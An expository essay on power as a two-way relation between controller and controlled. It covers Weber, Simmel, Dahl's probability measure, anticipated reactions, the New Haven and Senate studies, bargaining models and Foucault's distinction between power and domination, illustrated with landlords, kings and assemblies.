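# Power as a two-way relation between controller and controlled, and whether domination can be stable

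## What it means to call power a relation

Power, in the social sciences, is the ability of a person or group to bring about what it wants, and in particular to get other people to do what they would not otherwise do. Sociologists, political scientists and philosophers have never agreed on a more precise definition. They disagree in part about whether power is a relation or, as ordinary speech suggests, something a minister or a company has more or less of, like money. Many theorists hold that power exists only between parties: someone has it over someone else, in some matter, and the one who obeys also acts on the one who commands. On that view, obedience helps sustain an arrangement of power, and theorists need to explain why very unequal arrangements have often lasted for generations.

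The controller is the party that mainly directs the other's conduct in a given matter, and the other party is the controlled. For example, a landlord rents a flat to a tenant by the month. She sets the rent and the house rules, and he mostly does as she asks, so she is the controller and he is the controlled. These roles can change with the matter. If he teaches her piano, he is the controller during the lessons.

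Some researchers treat power as something a party has. In *Basics of Studying Power*, an introduction to the study of American elites, Domhoff advises investigators to treat power as an underlying trait of a group and to infer it from four signs: who gets most of what people value, who holds important positions, who wins policy disputes, and who has a reputation for power. This approach lets investigators compare groups. For instance, Domhoff infers that women are relatively powerless in business and government from the small share of leading posts they hold there.

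The political philosopher Iris Marion Young objected to picturing power as "a kind of stuff" that people own in larger or smaller amounts. According to Amy Allen's summary in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power* (2005), Young thought this picture treats an ongoing process as a fixed pattern of holdings and leaves out the institutions around any two people. She also thought it makes domination look like the concentration of power in a few hands, whereas she saw tight domination in the United States alongside widely dispersed power. The sociologist Richard Emerson had argued earlier, in *Power-Dependence Relations* (1962), that "X has power" is an empty statement until one adds over whom.

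A landlord can forbid her tenants to keep a dog only while she has tenants. If every flat stood empty, she would still have her deed, keys and bank balance, because these are possessions rather than relations between her and her tenants.

### Weber on power and rule

Most later definitions start from the German sociologist Max Weber (1864–1920). Weber (1922), in *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, the English translation of part of a posthumous book, defines power (*Macht*) as the probability that one party to a social relationship can get his way despite resistance, whatever that probability rests on. The German phrase, which Gabriel (2018) reprints in *Macht*, is *auch gegen Widerstreben*, "even against resistance". The landlord therefore has power even in months when the tenant does not resist, because the test is what would happen if he did.

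Weber found this concept of power too broad for much of his own work, because almost any personal quality or circumstance can put someone in a position to impose his will. He therefore added a narrower concept, *Herrschaft*, which his translators have rendered as imperative control, authority, domination and rule. It is the probability that a given group will obey a command with a particular content. The head of a household has it, and so does a Bedouin chief who levies contributions from caravans passing his stronghold, though the chief needs a following to do it.

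Weber holds that every true case of rule includes "a certain minimum of voluntary submission", by which he means that the person obeying has some interest in obeying. He uses "voluntary" broadly. Submission can come from habit or calculation, and Weber notes that people may also submit out of helplessness because they have no acceptable alternative.

Weber discusses a case similar to the landlord's, a big bank that can dictate terms to other banks and force them into a cartel. He says the bank has power, but rules the others only if it can issue orders that they obey as orders, regardless of content, and it supervises how they carry them out. By this standard, a landlord with the only vacant flat in town has power when she names the rent, and comes closer to ruling when she sets house rules, inspects the rooms and expects compliance because she is the landlord. Weber thought the transitions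 were gradual, with "all sorts of intermediate steps between mere indebtedness and debt slavery". He also held that a worker who can have a court enforce his wages has a right under a contract, which does not give him authority over his employer. The same is true of a tenant who wins a court order making the landlord mend the roof.

Rule in Weber's sense may be quite mild, since even a clerk who can resign tomorrow is subject to it. Domination in the stricter sense relevant to its stability is a very unequal power relation in which the controlled can do little to resist and have no realistic chance of taking the controller's place.

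### Simmel on subordination

Weber's contemporary Georg Simmel paid more attention to the person who obeys. In his 1896 essay *Superiority and Subordination as Subject-matter of Sociology*, Simmel argues that nobody would seek the upper hand without getting something out of it, and that whatever the superior gets must come back to him through what the subordinate does. This alone does little to show that power is a two-way relation, because a man who uses a tool also gets something back from it. Simmel accepts that in a truly absolute subordination the effect would return to the superior in the same way, and nothing in it would originate with the subordinate. But he claims that such a case "will scarcely occur among human beings", because subordinates nearly always bring some will and character of their own to the relation.

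Simmel later gave a fuller reason in *The Sociology of Georg Simmel*, where he argues that even the cruellest tyrant's coercion works through our wish to escape the threatened punishment. Anyone prepared to take the punishment could disobey, just as the tenant could keep his dog and lose the flat. Subordination therefore attaches a penalty to freedom, usually one we never think of accepting, and it destroys freedom outright only where the superior uses direct physical force.

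Simmel also gives the example of a despot who announces a penalty for an offence and so commits himself, at least on paper, not to impose a harsher one. Another example is a speaker who feels an apparently passive audience steering him. "All leaders are also led", Simmel writes, and he quotes a German party leader who said that he had to follow his followers because he was their leader.

These examples differ in strength. The despot's commitment is of little use to a subject who cannot hold him to it, and Simmel leaves aside whether the despot will honour it. For the claim that a hypnotised person influences the hypnotist, he relies on the word of one hypnotist. Part of his thesis is also true by definition. Simmel does not call a relation social if one party counts for so little that its effect drops out, as with a carpenter and his bench, so all social subordination must be interaction.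 His claim that people seldom count for so little to one another can still be tested against evidence.

### Power over and power to

"Power" can mean the ability to do something or the ability to get someone else to do something. A landlord has the power to repaint her own sitting room, which requires nobody's obedience. She has power over her tenant if she can get him to give up his dog.

"Power to" is a capacity. Thomas Hobbes meant this when he defined a person's power as his present means of getting some apparent future good. The political theorist Hanna Pitkin, whom Allen quotes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, noted that the word "power" is related to French and Latin verbs meaning "to be able." Weber defined "power over," and the political scientist Robert Dahl had it in mind when he wrote that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not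 otherwise do.

The philosopher Seth Lazar describes "power over" as a relation between two parties, each of which can be a person or a group. Lazar (2024), in *Automatic Authorities*, lists several ways for one party to use it: directly affecting how well the other's life goes, changing the other's options, or changing the other's beliefs and desires. A landlord might turn off the heating, add a fee for pets, or persuade the tenant that dogs are unhappy in flats. Lazar also separates the degree of power from its scope. The landlord may be able to evict the tenant, which is a high degree of power, but have no say over his work, friends or religion, which makes its scope narrow. Simmel had noticed something similar about a ruler's subjects, who bring only part of themselves into the relation, and he remarks that even in marriage one is never "wholly" married.

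Abizadeh (2023), in *The Grammar of Social Power*, describes a dispute between two camps over which notion of power is basic. One reduces all social power to power over others, while the other starts from the power to bring about outcomes. As Kolodny (2023) summarizes Abizadeh's own formula in *Partners and Patients*, an agent's social power over some type of outcome is a capacity to bring it about with the assistance of certain agents and despite others. An eviction fits this well, because the landlord brings it about despite the tenant and with the help of a judge and two bailiffs, whom the phrase "power over the tenant" leaves out. Pitkin thought the two concepts too different for a single account to cover both. Pamela Pansardi, quoted in *Conversation analysis and power*, regards them as two aspects of a single concept of social power, and both as relational.

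The distinction is useful in practice for studying domination, whoever is right. In *Reconceptualizing solidarity as power from below*, "power to" is the ability that dominated people draw on when they resist. A tenant who can read a lease or mend a boiler has power to do things that the landlord would otherwise control, but this does not give the tenant any "power over" the landlord.

### Three claims about one tenancy

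Writers who call power a relation easily move between three further claims without distinguishing them. The first is reciprocity, which means that controller and controlled influence each other, though not necessarily equally. The second is that the controlled can always resist. Resistance here means any action by the controlled that blocks control, changes it or makes it harder to exercise, whether or not the action ends it. The third and strongest claim is that controller and controlled can change places.

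The controlled can influence the controller without being able to resist. Suppose the landlord hears that her tenant has had a pay rise and puts up his rent by the same amount. His wage has influenced her decision, and he is worse off for it. He may also influence her on purpose, for example by suggesting a colour for the stairwell that she likes and chooses. Neither example shows that he can do anything about the rent. Now suppose that she lawfully has the locks changed while he is abroad, and that another family has moved in by the time he hears of it. His habits may have influenced which week she chose, but he had no chance to obstruct her. Someone who believes that resistance is always possible could reply that most tenants are at home when the bailiffs come and can at least delay them briefly by going limp. That may well be true, but it is a fact about evictions and can't be inferred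 from the effect of the tenant's wage on his rent.

Resistance also doesn't imply that controller and controlled can change places. Suppose a tenant withholds his rent when the boiler breaks, and his landlord has it repaired within the week. His resistance has worked, but she still owns the house, sets next year's rent and decides whether to renew his lease. He could win the same dispute every winter without gaining any say over how she lives.

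Influence from below does not necessarily make domination fragile, though some people conclude that it must. Others see that the people at the bottom never reach the top and wrongly conclude that they have no effect on those above them.

The tenancy can also change in several ways that the phrase "the balance of power shifted" doesn't distinguish. The tenant's withholding of rent was an act of resistance. A more even balance is a condition of the relation, and it can come about without him doing anything. If a block of cheap flats opens across the road, the landlord can no longer count on filling a vacancy, so she becomes more careful with him, though she still makes the rules.

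Reversal, in which the controlled party comes to control its former controller, is rarer. Suppose the landlord runs into debt and sells the house to the tenant, then stays on in her old flat and pays him rent. He can now forbid her to keep a cat. If she sells to a property company instead, that is replacement, because the controller has changed but the tenant's position is roughly the same. A single event can be both. The tenant's purchase of the house is a reversal between him and the landlord, but it is a replacement for the other four tenants. Having been a tenant himself may not make him any gentler with them.

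Exit differs from resistance because it ends the relation. A tenant who gives notice and leaves is no longer under the landlord's power, but her power over the next tenant is unchanged. A threat to leave unless she lowers the rent is resistance, since it puts pressure on her while the relation continues. Weber observes that an official can freely resign and that even a subject can sometimes give up that status. He says formal subjection is absolutely involuntary only in the limiting case of the slave.

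### What "stable" can mean

People who call an arrangement of power stable may mean that it has lasted a long time, that it could recover from a shock, or that it cannot end. An arrangement may have one of these properties without the others.

A relation can last a long time without being resilient, that is, able to return to the same terms after a disturbance. Perhaps nothing ever tested a forty-year tenancy, and one missed payment would have ended it. A two-year-old tenancy is more resilient if the parties went back to the same terms after the tenant lost his job, again after the ground floor flooded, and again after the landlord died and left the house to her daughter. Weber means resilience, or something near it, when he calls a chief's position relatively unstable if only material interest ties his staff to him. Such a staff might presumably serve for decades, so long as nobody else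 offers more.

"Stability" is best reserved for this capacity to survive shocks and challenges without reversal or collapse. A relation is stable only with respect to particular shocks, and its long duration is evidence of stability only if those shocks have occurred. Emerson uses "unstable" in another sense, for any unequal relation, because the stronger party is tempted to use its advantage, which sets off adjustments. This sense describes a pressure within the relation but leaves open whether or when the relation ends.

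Lock-in is a much stronger condition than ordinary resilience, one in which the chance of ending has fallen so low that an arrangement may last indefinitely. An arrangement with a one per cent chance of ending in any given year has about a 37 per cent chance of lasting a century, and would look very solid to anyone living under it. Its chance of lasting a thousand years is only about one in 23,000. To last indefinitely, an arrangement would need its yearly risk of ending to keep shrinking towards zero. Simmel writes that power over a large circle of people is "never a constant possession", because the ruler must keep winning and defending it. A ruler who does this reliably may last, but his rule is not locked in if it would lapse once he stopped.

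Whether domination is stable also depends on whether we mean a particular person's power or the position that person holds. When the landlord sells to the company, she loses her power over the tenants, but the position of landlord remains. Weber's Chinese monarchs are a larger example. Drought, flood or defeat could oblige a monarch to do public penance and might even force him to abdicate, because it was believed to show that he lacked the virtue of a true Son of Heaven. This belief could end a monarch's rule, but it presupposed the office he held.

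## Dahl's measure of who controls whom

Weber defined power as a probability but gave no method for estimating it. Robert Dahl proposed one in *The Concept of Power* (1957). He compared how likely people are to do something when another party acts with how likely they are to do it when that party does nothing. The same comparison in the opposite direction can measure the influence of the controlled over the controller.

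Dahl begins with a man on a street corner who commands all drivers to keep to the right. The drivers do so, but most people would think the man mad if he claimed power over them, because they were already driving on the right. A policeman who makes traffic turn at a junction where most cars usually go straight does have power over the drivers.

Dahl thought that "the President has some power over Congress" was true but not very useful. A fuller statement would give the base, means, scope and amount of that power. The base is whatever the President could exploit, such as his veto, the jobs he can hand out or his popularity with voters. The base has no effect until he uses it, and the means are the ways he uses it, such as promising a judgeship or threatening a veto. The scope is the set of responses he can affect, such as passing a bill or failing to override a veto. The amount is a probability,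 such as a nine in ten chance that the Senate will let his veto stand if he promises judgeships to five key senators.

Nine in ten sounds impressive, but the Senate might have let the veto stand anyway. Dahl therefore subtracts one probability from another and calls the result M, from the German *Macht*:

M = P(response, given the act) − P(response, without the act)

Suppose the Senate votes for a tax increase with probability 0.4 if the President appeals for one on national television, and with probability 0.1 if he doesn't. M, the difference between these probabilities, is then 0.3. The President has some power over the vote, even though the Senate will usually reject the increase when he appeals for it.

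Dahl's other example is a student called Jones, who has about one chance in a hundred of reading *The Great Transformation* over the holidays. If Dahl asks him politely to read it, the chance is still one in a hundred, so M is zero for a polite request. If Dahl threatens to fail him, the chance rises to 99 in a hundred and M is 0.98. The teacher, the student and the book are the same in both cases, so M depends on the means used as well as on the two people.

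M can also be negative. Dahl imagines that whenever he asks his son to stay at home and mow the lawn, the boy goes swimming, although he would otherwise have stayed. As the political scientist William Riker pointed out in *Some Ambiguities in the Notion of Power* (1964), a negative M describes a reaction of spite, not the son's power over his father. A father who knows about the spite can get the lawn mown by ordering his son to swim. Measuring the son's power over his father requires a separate calculation, with the son's act first and the father's response second.

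Dahl adds two conditions. The act must come before the response, and there must be some connection between the parties. If there is none, an investigator can stop looking. He illustrates the first condition with a company president whose top officials comply at once with every new policy he announces. Investigation shows that the head of the sales department had suggested each policy to him beforehand. An observer who considered only what followed the announcement would have wrongly concluded that the president, rather than the head of sales, was the source of the policies.

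### A king and an assembly

Suppose a king is deciding whether to ask an assembly for a tax. The assembly passes the tax with probability 0.9 if he asks and 0.1 if he doesn't, so his M over its vote is 0.8. The assembly signals consent or refusal before he decides, and he asks with probability 0.9 after a signal of consent and 0.05 after a signal of refusal, so its M over his request is 0.85.

These figures are compatible because the signal comes before the request and the request comes before the vote. If the vote depends only on whether the king has asked, the tax has an overall chance of 0.82 after a signal of consent and 0.14 after a signal of refusal. The assembly can therefore make a tax much less likely before anyone votes.

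The assembly's 0.85 and the king's 0.8 do not show which is stronger, because they concern different responses, asking for a tax and granting one. Dahl makes the same point about himself and the New Haven police. He can get ten students to attend a Friday examination they would rather miss, and the police can stop about half the students parked near his office from overstaying the limit. He thought we could not say who has more power unless we were prepared to treat the responses and the people as comparable. In our case the assembly is the controller over whether the king asks for a tax, and the king is the controller over whether the assembly grants it.

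The king is adjusting to a response he expects. The political scientist Carl Friedrich described this "rule of anticipated reactions" in 1937, as Baldwin notes in *The Faces of Power Revisited*. The rule is important for claims about reciprocity because much of the influence of the controlled may consist of things the controller never tries. If the king keeps quiet because he expects a refusal, there is no request, vote or quarrel to observe.

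The rule was hard to fit into Dahl's original formula, which requires A to act. If the assembly sends no signal and the king simply guesses its mood, the assembly has done nothing that could be used to calculate the first probability. According to Baldwin, Dahl dealt with this in 1976, following a book by his former student Jack Nagel, by treating A's preferences as what leads to a change in B's behaviour. We would then compare how often the king requests a tax when the assembly wants one with how often he requests one when it does not.

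Dahl says that M does not depend on what A intends, so the tenant whose pay rise led his landlord to raise the rent would have a large M over her decision. Baldwin thinks Dahl's verbal definition is narrower, because to "get" someone to do something implies a purpose. The narrower reading is a better guide to whether the tenant can resist.

### Thirty-four senators and a chameleon

Dahl, James March and David Nasatir tried the idea out on the United States Senate. Dahl reports that they took the 34 senators who had held office continuously from early 1946 to late 1954 and set out to rank them by influence over the Senate's votes, once for foreign policy and once for taxes and the economy.

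Ideally, the researchers would have known what each senator did before each vote, including when he did nothing. No such record existed, so they treated his recorded vote as a sign of what he had done beforehand. They then compared senators in pairs. Roughly, Senator George counted as more powerful than Senator Knowland if the Senate passed measures more often when George was for them and Knowland against than when their positions were reversed. Of the 561 possible pairs, they tabulated 158 for foreign policy and 206 for taxes and the economy.

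George ranked in the top group in both areas, as did Senators Hoey and Maybank. Others ranked high in one area and low in the other. Dahl found the results roughly consistent with what people already knew about the Senate. That agreement is reassuring, but it is a weak test because observers can share a mistaken impression.

He also saw a serious flaw in the measure. Suppose a senator takes no position in advance, guesses how the majority will vote and votes with it. If he always guesses right, he ranks at the top, although the Senate controls him and he has no effect on it. Dahl called this the problem of the chameleon. A special case is the satellite, who copies one powerful colleague and so ranks as high as that colleague. Dahl illustrated this with Hoey as a satellite of George, but said he had no evidence that Hoey behaved this way.

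An investigator who credits the chameleon with influence has reversed cause and effect in a case of anticipated reactions, and could make the same mistake about the king. Suppose the assembly is willing to grant a tax in half of all years. It passes one with probability 0.95 when willing and 0.05 when unwilling, whether or not the king asks. His request makes no difference, so his true M is zero. Suppose also that he asks nine times in ten when he knows the assembly is willing, and one time in twenty when he knows it isn't. A historian will find that taxes passed after 90 per cent of his requests and in only about 14 per cent of the years without one. The difference gives an apparent M of about 0.77, almost as high as that of the king whose requests do change votes.

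Telling the two kings apart requires knowing what would have happened if the king had asked an unwilling assembly, or had kept silent before a willing one. Dahl's similar remedy for the Senate would count only the occasions when a senator actually worked for or against a measure, which requires watching the senator before the vote. He doubted that anyone could collect many such observations, even for a body as visible as the Senate, but he kept the definition as a standard for judging how defective the practical measures are.

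### Voters and leaders in New Haven

In *Who Governs?* (1961), Dahl studied New Haven, Connecticut, to find out who actually governs a city where nearly every adult may vote but other political resources are very unequal. In 1957 the city's fifty largest property owners, most of them corporations, made up less than one-sixteenth of one per cent of taxpayers but held nearly a third of the assessed value of real property.

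Dahl studied urban redevelopment, public education and party nominations. Very few people had much direct influence, which he defined as successfully initiating or vetoing proposals. Many citizens had none, but most had a moderate amount of indirect influence because elected leaders constantly kept in mind the "real or imagined preferences of constituents". Leaders also read election results as approval of certain lines of policy, so the results mattered between elections too. Jack Walker, who criticizes this view of democracy in *A Critique of the Elitist Theory of Democracy* (1966), describes the mechanism as leaders anticipating how the public will react.

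The word "imagined" matters because a mayor who drops a plan after misjudging the voters is constrained by his belief about them, not by what they want. Dahl also recognised that leaders shape the preferences they respond to. If a mayor talks people into wanting a new road and then builds it, he has done as they wish, but it is hard to say who controlled whom. Dahl thought that direct evidence probably could not settle this at the time. He argued that leaders would find it harder to shape opinion when they disagreed and competed for support, because citizens could then hear more than one account.

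Leaders differed from one issue to another in New Haven. Dahl rejected the theory that a hidden group of wealthy notables ran the city, partly because none of the fifty prominent citizens interviewed for the study hinted that such a group existed. *Democracy's Power Structure*, a review of Dahl's book, identifies the mayor as the common link between specialised leaders, who included businessmen, party politicians and civil servants. People who had a lot of one resource no longer reliably had a lot of the others, a pattern Dahl called "dispersed inequalities".

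People also left resources unused. Dahl found it a paradox that the city's economic notables, with their seemingly superior means, had only limited direct influence on local government. Dahl's typical citizen, as Walker summarises him, attends mainly to his job and family but may exert himself politically when government threatens something he cares about. If so, his usual influence is a poor guide to the influence he could have if he tried. Walker objected that this account gives citizens only the passive role of judging policies after the fact. He also thought that political scientists should ask why people are apathetic before explaining how their apathy helps the system run smoothly.

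The finding about business is disputed. According to *"Who Governs" the city?*, a post on the blog Legally Sociable, Domhoff studied New Haven again in the 1970s, partly using research that Dahl had given him. He concluded that Dahl had underestimated the business community's power, exaggerated the divisions among leaders and relied too much on what his interviewees told him.

### Issues that never reach a vote

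Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz raised a different objection in 1962. As Baldwin recounts, they argued that a study of who initiates and vetoes proposals overlooks the power to keep a proposal from being considered. If nobody on a city council brings up factory smoke, a researcher who counts victories in council debates will find none for the factory owners, even if the owners are the reason nobody brought it up. Steven Lukes later added that the powerful may shape what people want, leaving no complaints to suppress.

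Baldwin replies that the critics misread Dahl. Bachrach and Baratz never cite the 1957 article, and they attack only one of the six practical measures of influence in the New Haven book. Dahl had discussed agenda control in print as early as 1953. He also once worked out how to distinguish some 14,000 types of influence, which makes it odd to call his view one-dimensional. Baldwin adds that Lukes concedes that the 1957 concept is broad enough to include agenda control.

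Baldwin seems right about the concept. The response can be "the council debates the smoke". If its probability is 0.6 when the owners don't object and 0.1 when they do, the owners have a good deal of power over the agenda, and Dahl's formula expresses it. But this doesn't tell us whether Dahl counted enough of that power in New Haven. The objection was always more damaging to the practical measure than to the definition, and Baldwin himself says the debate was mainly about method.

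An absence of debate is also hard to interpret. *Nondecisions and Power* (1975) criticises Bachrach and Baratz for failing to separate cases in which someone covertly blocks an issue from those that result from a general bias in the community. An investigator can look for a person and an act when someone has blocked the issue, but there may be neither when the cause is a general bias.

Leaders and residents may each hold back a proposal because of how they expect others to react. The residents may drop a complaint because they expect the factory owners to defeat it, and the mayor may drop a road scheme because he expects the residents to vote him out. A count of successful proposals misses this influence in both cases because nobody makes a proposal. Anyone who credits voters with influence over plans that leaders never dared to propose must allow that leaders may have similar influence over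 demands that voters never made.

### Power as bargaining

M measures how much behaviour changes but leaves out what the change costs. Suppose two students are equally certain to read the book when their teacher threatens to fail them. If they failed, one would lose a scholarship, while the other could retake the course in the summer. M is the same for both, though the teacher has a much stronger hold on the first. In *Measurement of social power, opportunity costs, and the theory of two-person bargaining games* (1962), the economist John Harsanyi proposed including both the cost to A of acquiring or using power over B and the cost to B of not complying, which he called the strength of A's power. As Baldwin points out, Dahl welcomed the idea in an appendix to his New Haven study but said it had reached him too late to use.

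When each party can put pressure on the other, Harsanyi treats their relation as a bargaining game. The outcome depends on what each can offer, what each can threaten and what each would have without an agreement. Rausser and Swinnen credit him with bringing mathematical rigour to a subject that only sociologists had studied. This is a little unfair to Dahl, who had published his formula five years earlier.

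John Nash's earlier and simpler model of bargaining shows why this matters. Suppose that the king and the assembly can raise 100 bags of silver if they agree, and must divide it between his war and the roads that the assembly wants. If talks fail, neither gets anything. When both sides value each bag equally, Nash's solution splits the gain from agreement evenly, so each gets 50. Now suppose that the king could raise 40 bags by selling land if talks failed. Agreement then adds only 60 bags to what they would have without it. They split that gain evenly, so the king ends up with 70 bags and the assembly with 30. The assembly may still pass the tax as reliably as before when asked, leaving the king's M over its vote at 0.8, but on much worse terms for the assembly.

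Riker also describes the sociologist Georg Karlsson's way of combining the two directions. Karlsson measures A's power over B by the gap between the best and worst outcomes that A can bring about for B. Subtracting B's power over A gives A's relative power. Riker observes that a negative result, unlike a negative M, naturally means that B has more power over A than A has over B. The subtraction makes sense only if we can compare a gain to one party with a gain to the other, which is easier with bags of silver than with freedom or fear.

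Both measures deal with people in pairs. Riker imagines three people who have equal chances of deciding an outcome but no influence over one another. M is zero for every pair, even though any of the three may decide the outcome. Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik had proposed an index in 1954 that handles this case. A voter's power is the share of all possible voting orders in which that person's vote turns a losing side into a winning one, so each of the three has a power of one-third. Harsanyi, in *Measurement of social power in n-person reciprocal power situations* (1962), generalised that index to groups whose members all have some power over one another. He separated the chance that the group adopts the policy a person wants from the strength of the incentives that the person can give others to agree.

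### Why M cannot show whether a relation will last

Two kings may each have an M of 0.8 over their assemblies, even if one assembly votes as asked because its members' grandfathers did, and the other because the king has soldiers camped outside whom he can pay only until May. M does not capture this difference. Harsanyi's costs would capture part of it, since refusal is more dangerous in the second kingdom, but they too would describe the position before the money runs out.

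The assembly's own power may be just as fragile. Its M of 0.85 depends on the king not asking for a tax when it signals refusal. But on the figures given earlier, the assembly will grant the tax nine times in ten if he asks anyway. Suppose he becomes desperate for money one year, ignores the signal and gets his tax. He may then ask with probability 0.9 every year, whatever the assembly signals. Its M over his request would fall from 0.85 to zero, and someone who had studied only his past requests would have had no warning.

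Past behaviour is even less useful for estimating the effects of acts that nobody has tried. If an assembly has never refused all taxes at once or deposed a king, there is no record from which to estimate what would happen if it did. Small values of M from below, measured over the ordinary business of a quiet reign, are therefore compatible with either a large capacity to resist or none.

New Haven provides an example on a longer timescale. According to *Who Governs?*, a small patrician elite held the highest social standing, the wealth, the best education and the main public and religious offices until about 1840. In 1830, the elite's M would presumably have been high on almost any matter, and just as high as that of an oligarchy that would last another two hundred years. Industrialists then took over the wealth and the public offices. Later, politicians from immigrant, working-class families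 won office because they were popular with voters, and the office gave them jobs to hand out.

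## Foucault on resistance, reversal and domination

Dahl's M can be high in one direction and zero in the other, so under his definition others can control a person completely while that person has no influence over them. The French philosopher and historian Michel Foucault (1926–1984) held that power always leaves the controlled some way to resist. His best-known sentence on the subject is "Where there is power, there is resistance". He came to hold that relations of power can freeze, although that sentence can seem to imply that no domination lasts. In his view, a marriage could stay frozen however often the wife outwitted her husband.

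### Acting on actions and acting on bodies

*The Subject and Power* (Foucault, 1982) defines the exercise of power as action upon other people's actions, including actions they have not yet taken. A landlord who adds a fee for pets acts on her tenant's decision about getting a dog. Violence acts directly on a body or a thing, and at the extreme it leaves the victim nothing to decide. Bailiffs who carry the tenant down the stairs use violence in this sense. If the landlord threatens to send them unless the dog goes, she is exercising power, because the tenant can still choose between the dog and the flat.

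For Foucault, a relation is one of power only if the controller treats the other party throughout as someone who acts and that party has a range of possible responses. He plays on the French verb *conduire*, which means "to lead" and, in its reflexive form, "to behave". He also calls the exercise of power "government", in a sixteenth-century sense that covered directing children, souls, families and the sick as well as states. Governing people in this sense means shaping what they are able to do.

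Violence and consent can both serve as instruments of power, but Foucault denies that power consists in either. Soldiers who massacre one village use violence on its people and may also exercise power over the next village, where people hear the news and pay their taxes. Simmel had drawn nearly the same line between power and direct physical force.

Foucault's earlier work fits this distinction poorly. Judith Butler, in *Bodies and power, revisited*, quotes a passage from *Discipline and Punish* (1975), his history of the prison, in which power relations have "an immediate hold" on the body and mark, train and torture it. By his 1982 definition, torturing a body is violence. Freyenhagen (2026), in *A minimum of domination*, argues that even in the prison book Foucault mostly describes power as shaping what people can do, with violence often present only as something to fear. This is a fair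 account of the prison's timetables and surveillance, but it doesn't explain the word "torture". Foucault had probably not yet distinguished power from violence. In 1984 he admitted that he was unsure whether he had written clearly about power when he first took up the subject.

### From *The Will to Knowledge* to the last interviews

The sentence about resistance comes from a chapter on method in *The history of sexuality* (Foucault, 1978), first published in French in 1976 as *The Will to Knowledge*. Foucault adds that resistance is never outside power. He was attacking the habit of treating power as a law that a sovereign lays down and subjects obey or break. He argued that people exercise power from countless points, in families, workshops and institutions. When he wrote that power "comes from below", he meant that the great dominations rest on these local relations, not that the people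 at the bottom are in charge.

Foucault thought resistance was as scattered as power. He rejected the idea of a single source of all rebellions and listed resistances that are solitary, violent, improbable or quick to compromise. They are spread unevenly, and a revolution becomes possible when they join up into a strategy. He added that a point of resistance can serve the other side as a target, a support or a handle. For example, a landlord may use his tenants' rowdy party to justify putting a camera in the hall.

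In one of Foucault's examples, nineteenth-century psychiatrists, lawyers and novelists began to write about homosexuality as a distinct condition. Their writing helped to extend social control over homosexuals. It also gave homosexuals a vocabulary for demanding acceptance as legitimate or natural, often in the same medical categories that doctors had used to disqualify them. Foucault called this a "reverse" discourse. It was effective resistance, but not a reversal in the strict sense, because the patients did not come to control their psychiatrists.

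In the 1982 essay, Foucault argued that power exists only where the controlled are free to refuse, because otherwise it would be the same as physical compulsion. He concluded that every relation of power contains a potential struggle, and that power and struggle are each "a point of possible reversal" for the other. The sociologist Anthony Giddens made the related claim that to be an agent is to be able to act otherwise.

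In the same essay, Foucault says that a struggle ends when "stable mechanisms" replace the free play of moves and counter-moves, so that the winner can direct the loser's conduct with reasonable certainty. He describes domination as a situation that people more or less take for granted and that a long confrontation has consolidated. He also argues that a controller who tries to suppress all insubordination will reach a limit. Either he makes the others completely helpless, in which case victory over them replaces power, or he turns the people he governs into open adversaries.

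Foucault gave his clearest account in an interview on 20 January 1984, *The Ethics of the Concern of the Self as a Practice of Freedom* (Foucault, 1984). He says that power is present whenever one person tries to control another's conduct, and that such relations can change and even reverse. For example, a younger person may begin a conversation with Foucault feeling intimidated by his age, and by the end Foucault may feel intimidated by the other's youth. In a state of domination, these relations have become "blocked, frozen" because a person or group has used economic, political or military means to prevent any reversal.

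In a passage of the interview that Freyenhagen quotes in full, Foucault distinguishes three levels:

- **Strategic games** are attempts by free people to steer one another. Lovers who take turns at leading are playing such a game.
- **Techniques of government** are the methods by which people direct a household, an institution or a state. Freyenhagen's example of this middle level is a professor and a student. The professor sets the work and marks it, but the student can ignore her instructions, contest a mark, make a complaint, or fill in an assessment of her teaching that affects her promotion.
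- **States of domination** are the frozen relations, and Foucault remarks that they are what people ordinarily call power.

He thought the middle level needed study because techniques of government often establish domination and keep it going.

### The chained man, the last way out and the wife

Foucault wrote in 1982 that "slavery is not a power relationship when man is in chains". The word "when" limits the claim, so it does not deny that masters can have power over slaves. As far as the chains hold the man in place, his master acts on his body rather than his choices, and the man can neither resist nor reverse the relation. But if the master orders him to row and threatens to whip him, he can refuse and take the whipping. The order is therefore an exercise of power by Foucault's test, even though the man is still chained. A slave may be under constraint in one matter and under power in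 another.

In the 1984 interview, Foucault says that even when one person has "total power" over another, this is a relation of power only while the controlled person could still kill himself or kill the other. Either act would end the relation, as a tenant's departure does, but someone would die. The possibility might also restrain a master who fears for his own life or doesn't want to lose a valuable worker, which would give the slave some influence while the relation continues. Neither act reverses the relation. A slave who kills his master does not come to control him, and if the master's son inherits the estate, the other slaves just have a new master. Foucault's threshold for a relation of power is therefore very low, since a relation can meet it even if the controlled person has no way to improve its terms without dying.

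Foucault's example of a state of domination is conventional marriage in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. He argues that the wife had some power too, because she could deceive her husband, take his money or refuse him sex. But he still counts her as dominated, because these "stratagems" never reversed the situation and put her in control.

It is unclear how much Foucault meant to conclude from the example, which he calls "very paradigmatic" in one English version and "very simplified" in the other. It can't be true of every couple, since some wives surely ruled their husbands. It is more plausible as a claim about the position of wife, which stayed below that of husband whatever happened in a particular house. On Foucault's account, then, everyday resistance and domination coexisted for two centuries.

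### Whether domination is a kind of power

Foucault can be read as treating power and domination as separate categories, or as treating domination as one end of the range of power relations. The first reading has good support in the texts. Foucault says in the interview that by relations of power he means "something different from states of domination". He says that without any possibility of resistance there would be no power relation, and he does not count the man in chains as being in one. Freyenhagen also cites a later passage in the interview, where Foucault imagines societies in which the ways of determining other people's behaviour are so settled in advance that there is nothing left to do.

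The wife is the main difficulty for this reading, because she could still resist while in a state of domination. Foucault's description of domination as a frozen power relation also counts against it, since a frozen power relation would still seem to be a power relation. In a 1983 interview that Freyenhagen quotes, Foucault wondered whether the distinction was "something of a verbal one". Freyenhagen thinks the texts don't settle the matter, but he finds the continuum more coherent. He puts open games at one end, where people can resist and swap roles without restriction, and domination at the other, where they have no freedom and cannot swap roles. Techniques of government come in between.

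Foucault's example makes better sense if domination covers a stretch near the end of the range, not just the very end. The wife had some freedom, so the narrower definition would exclude her.

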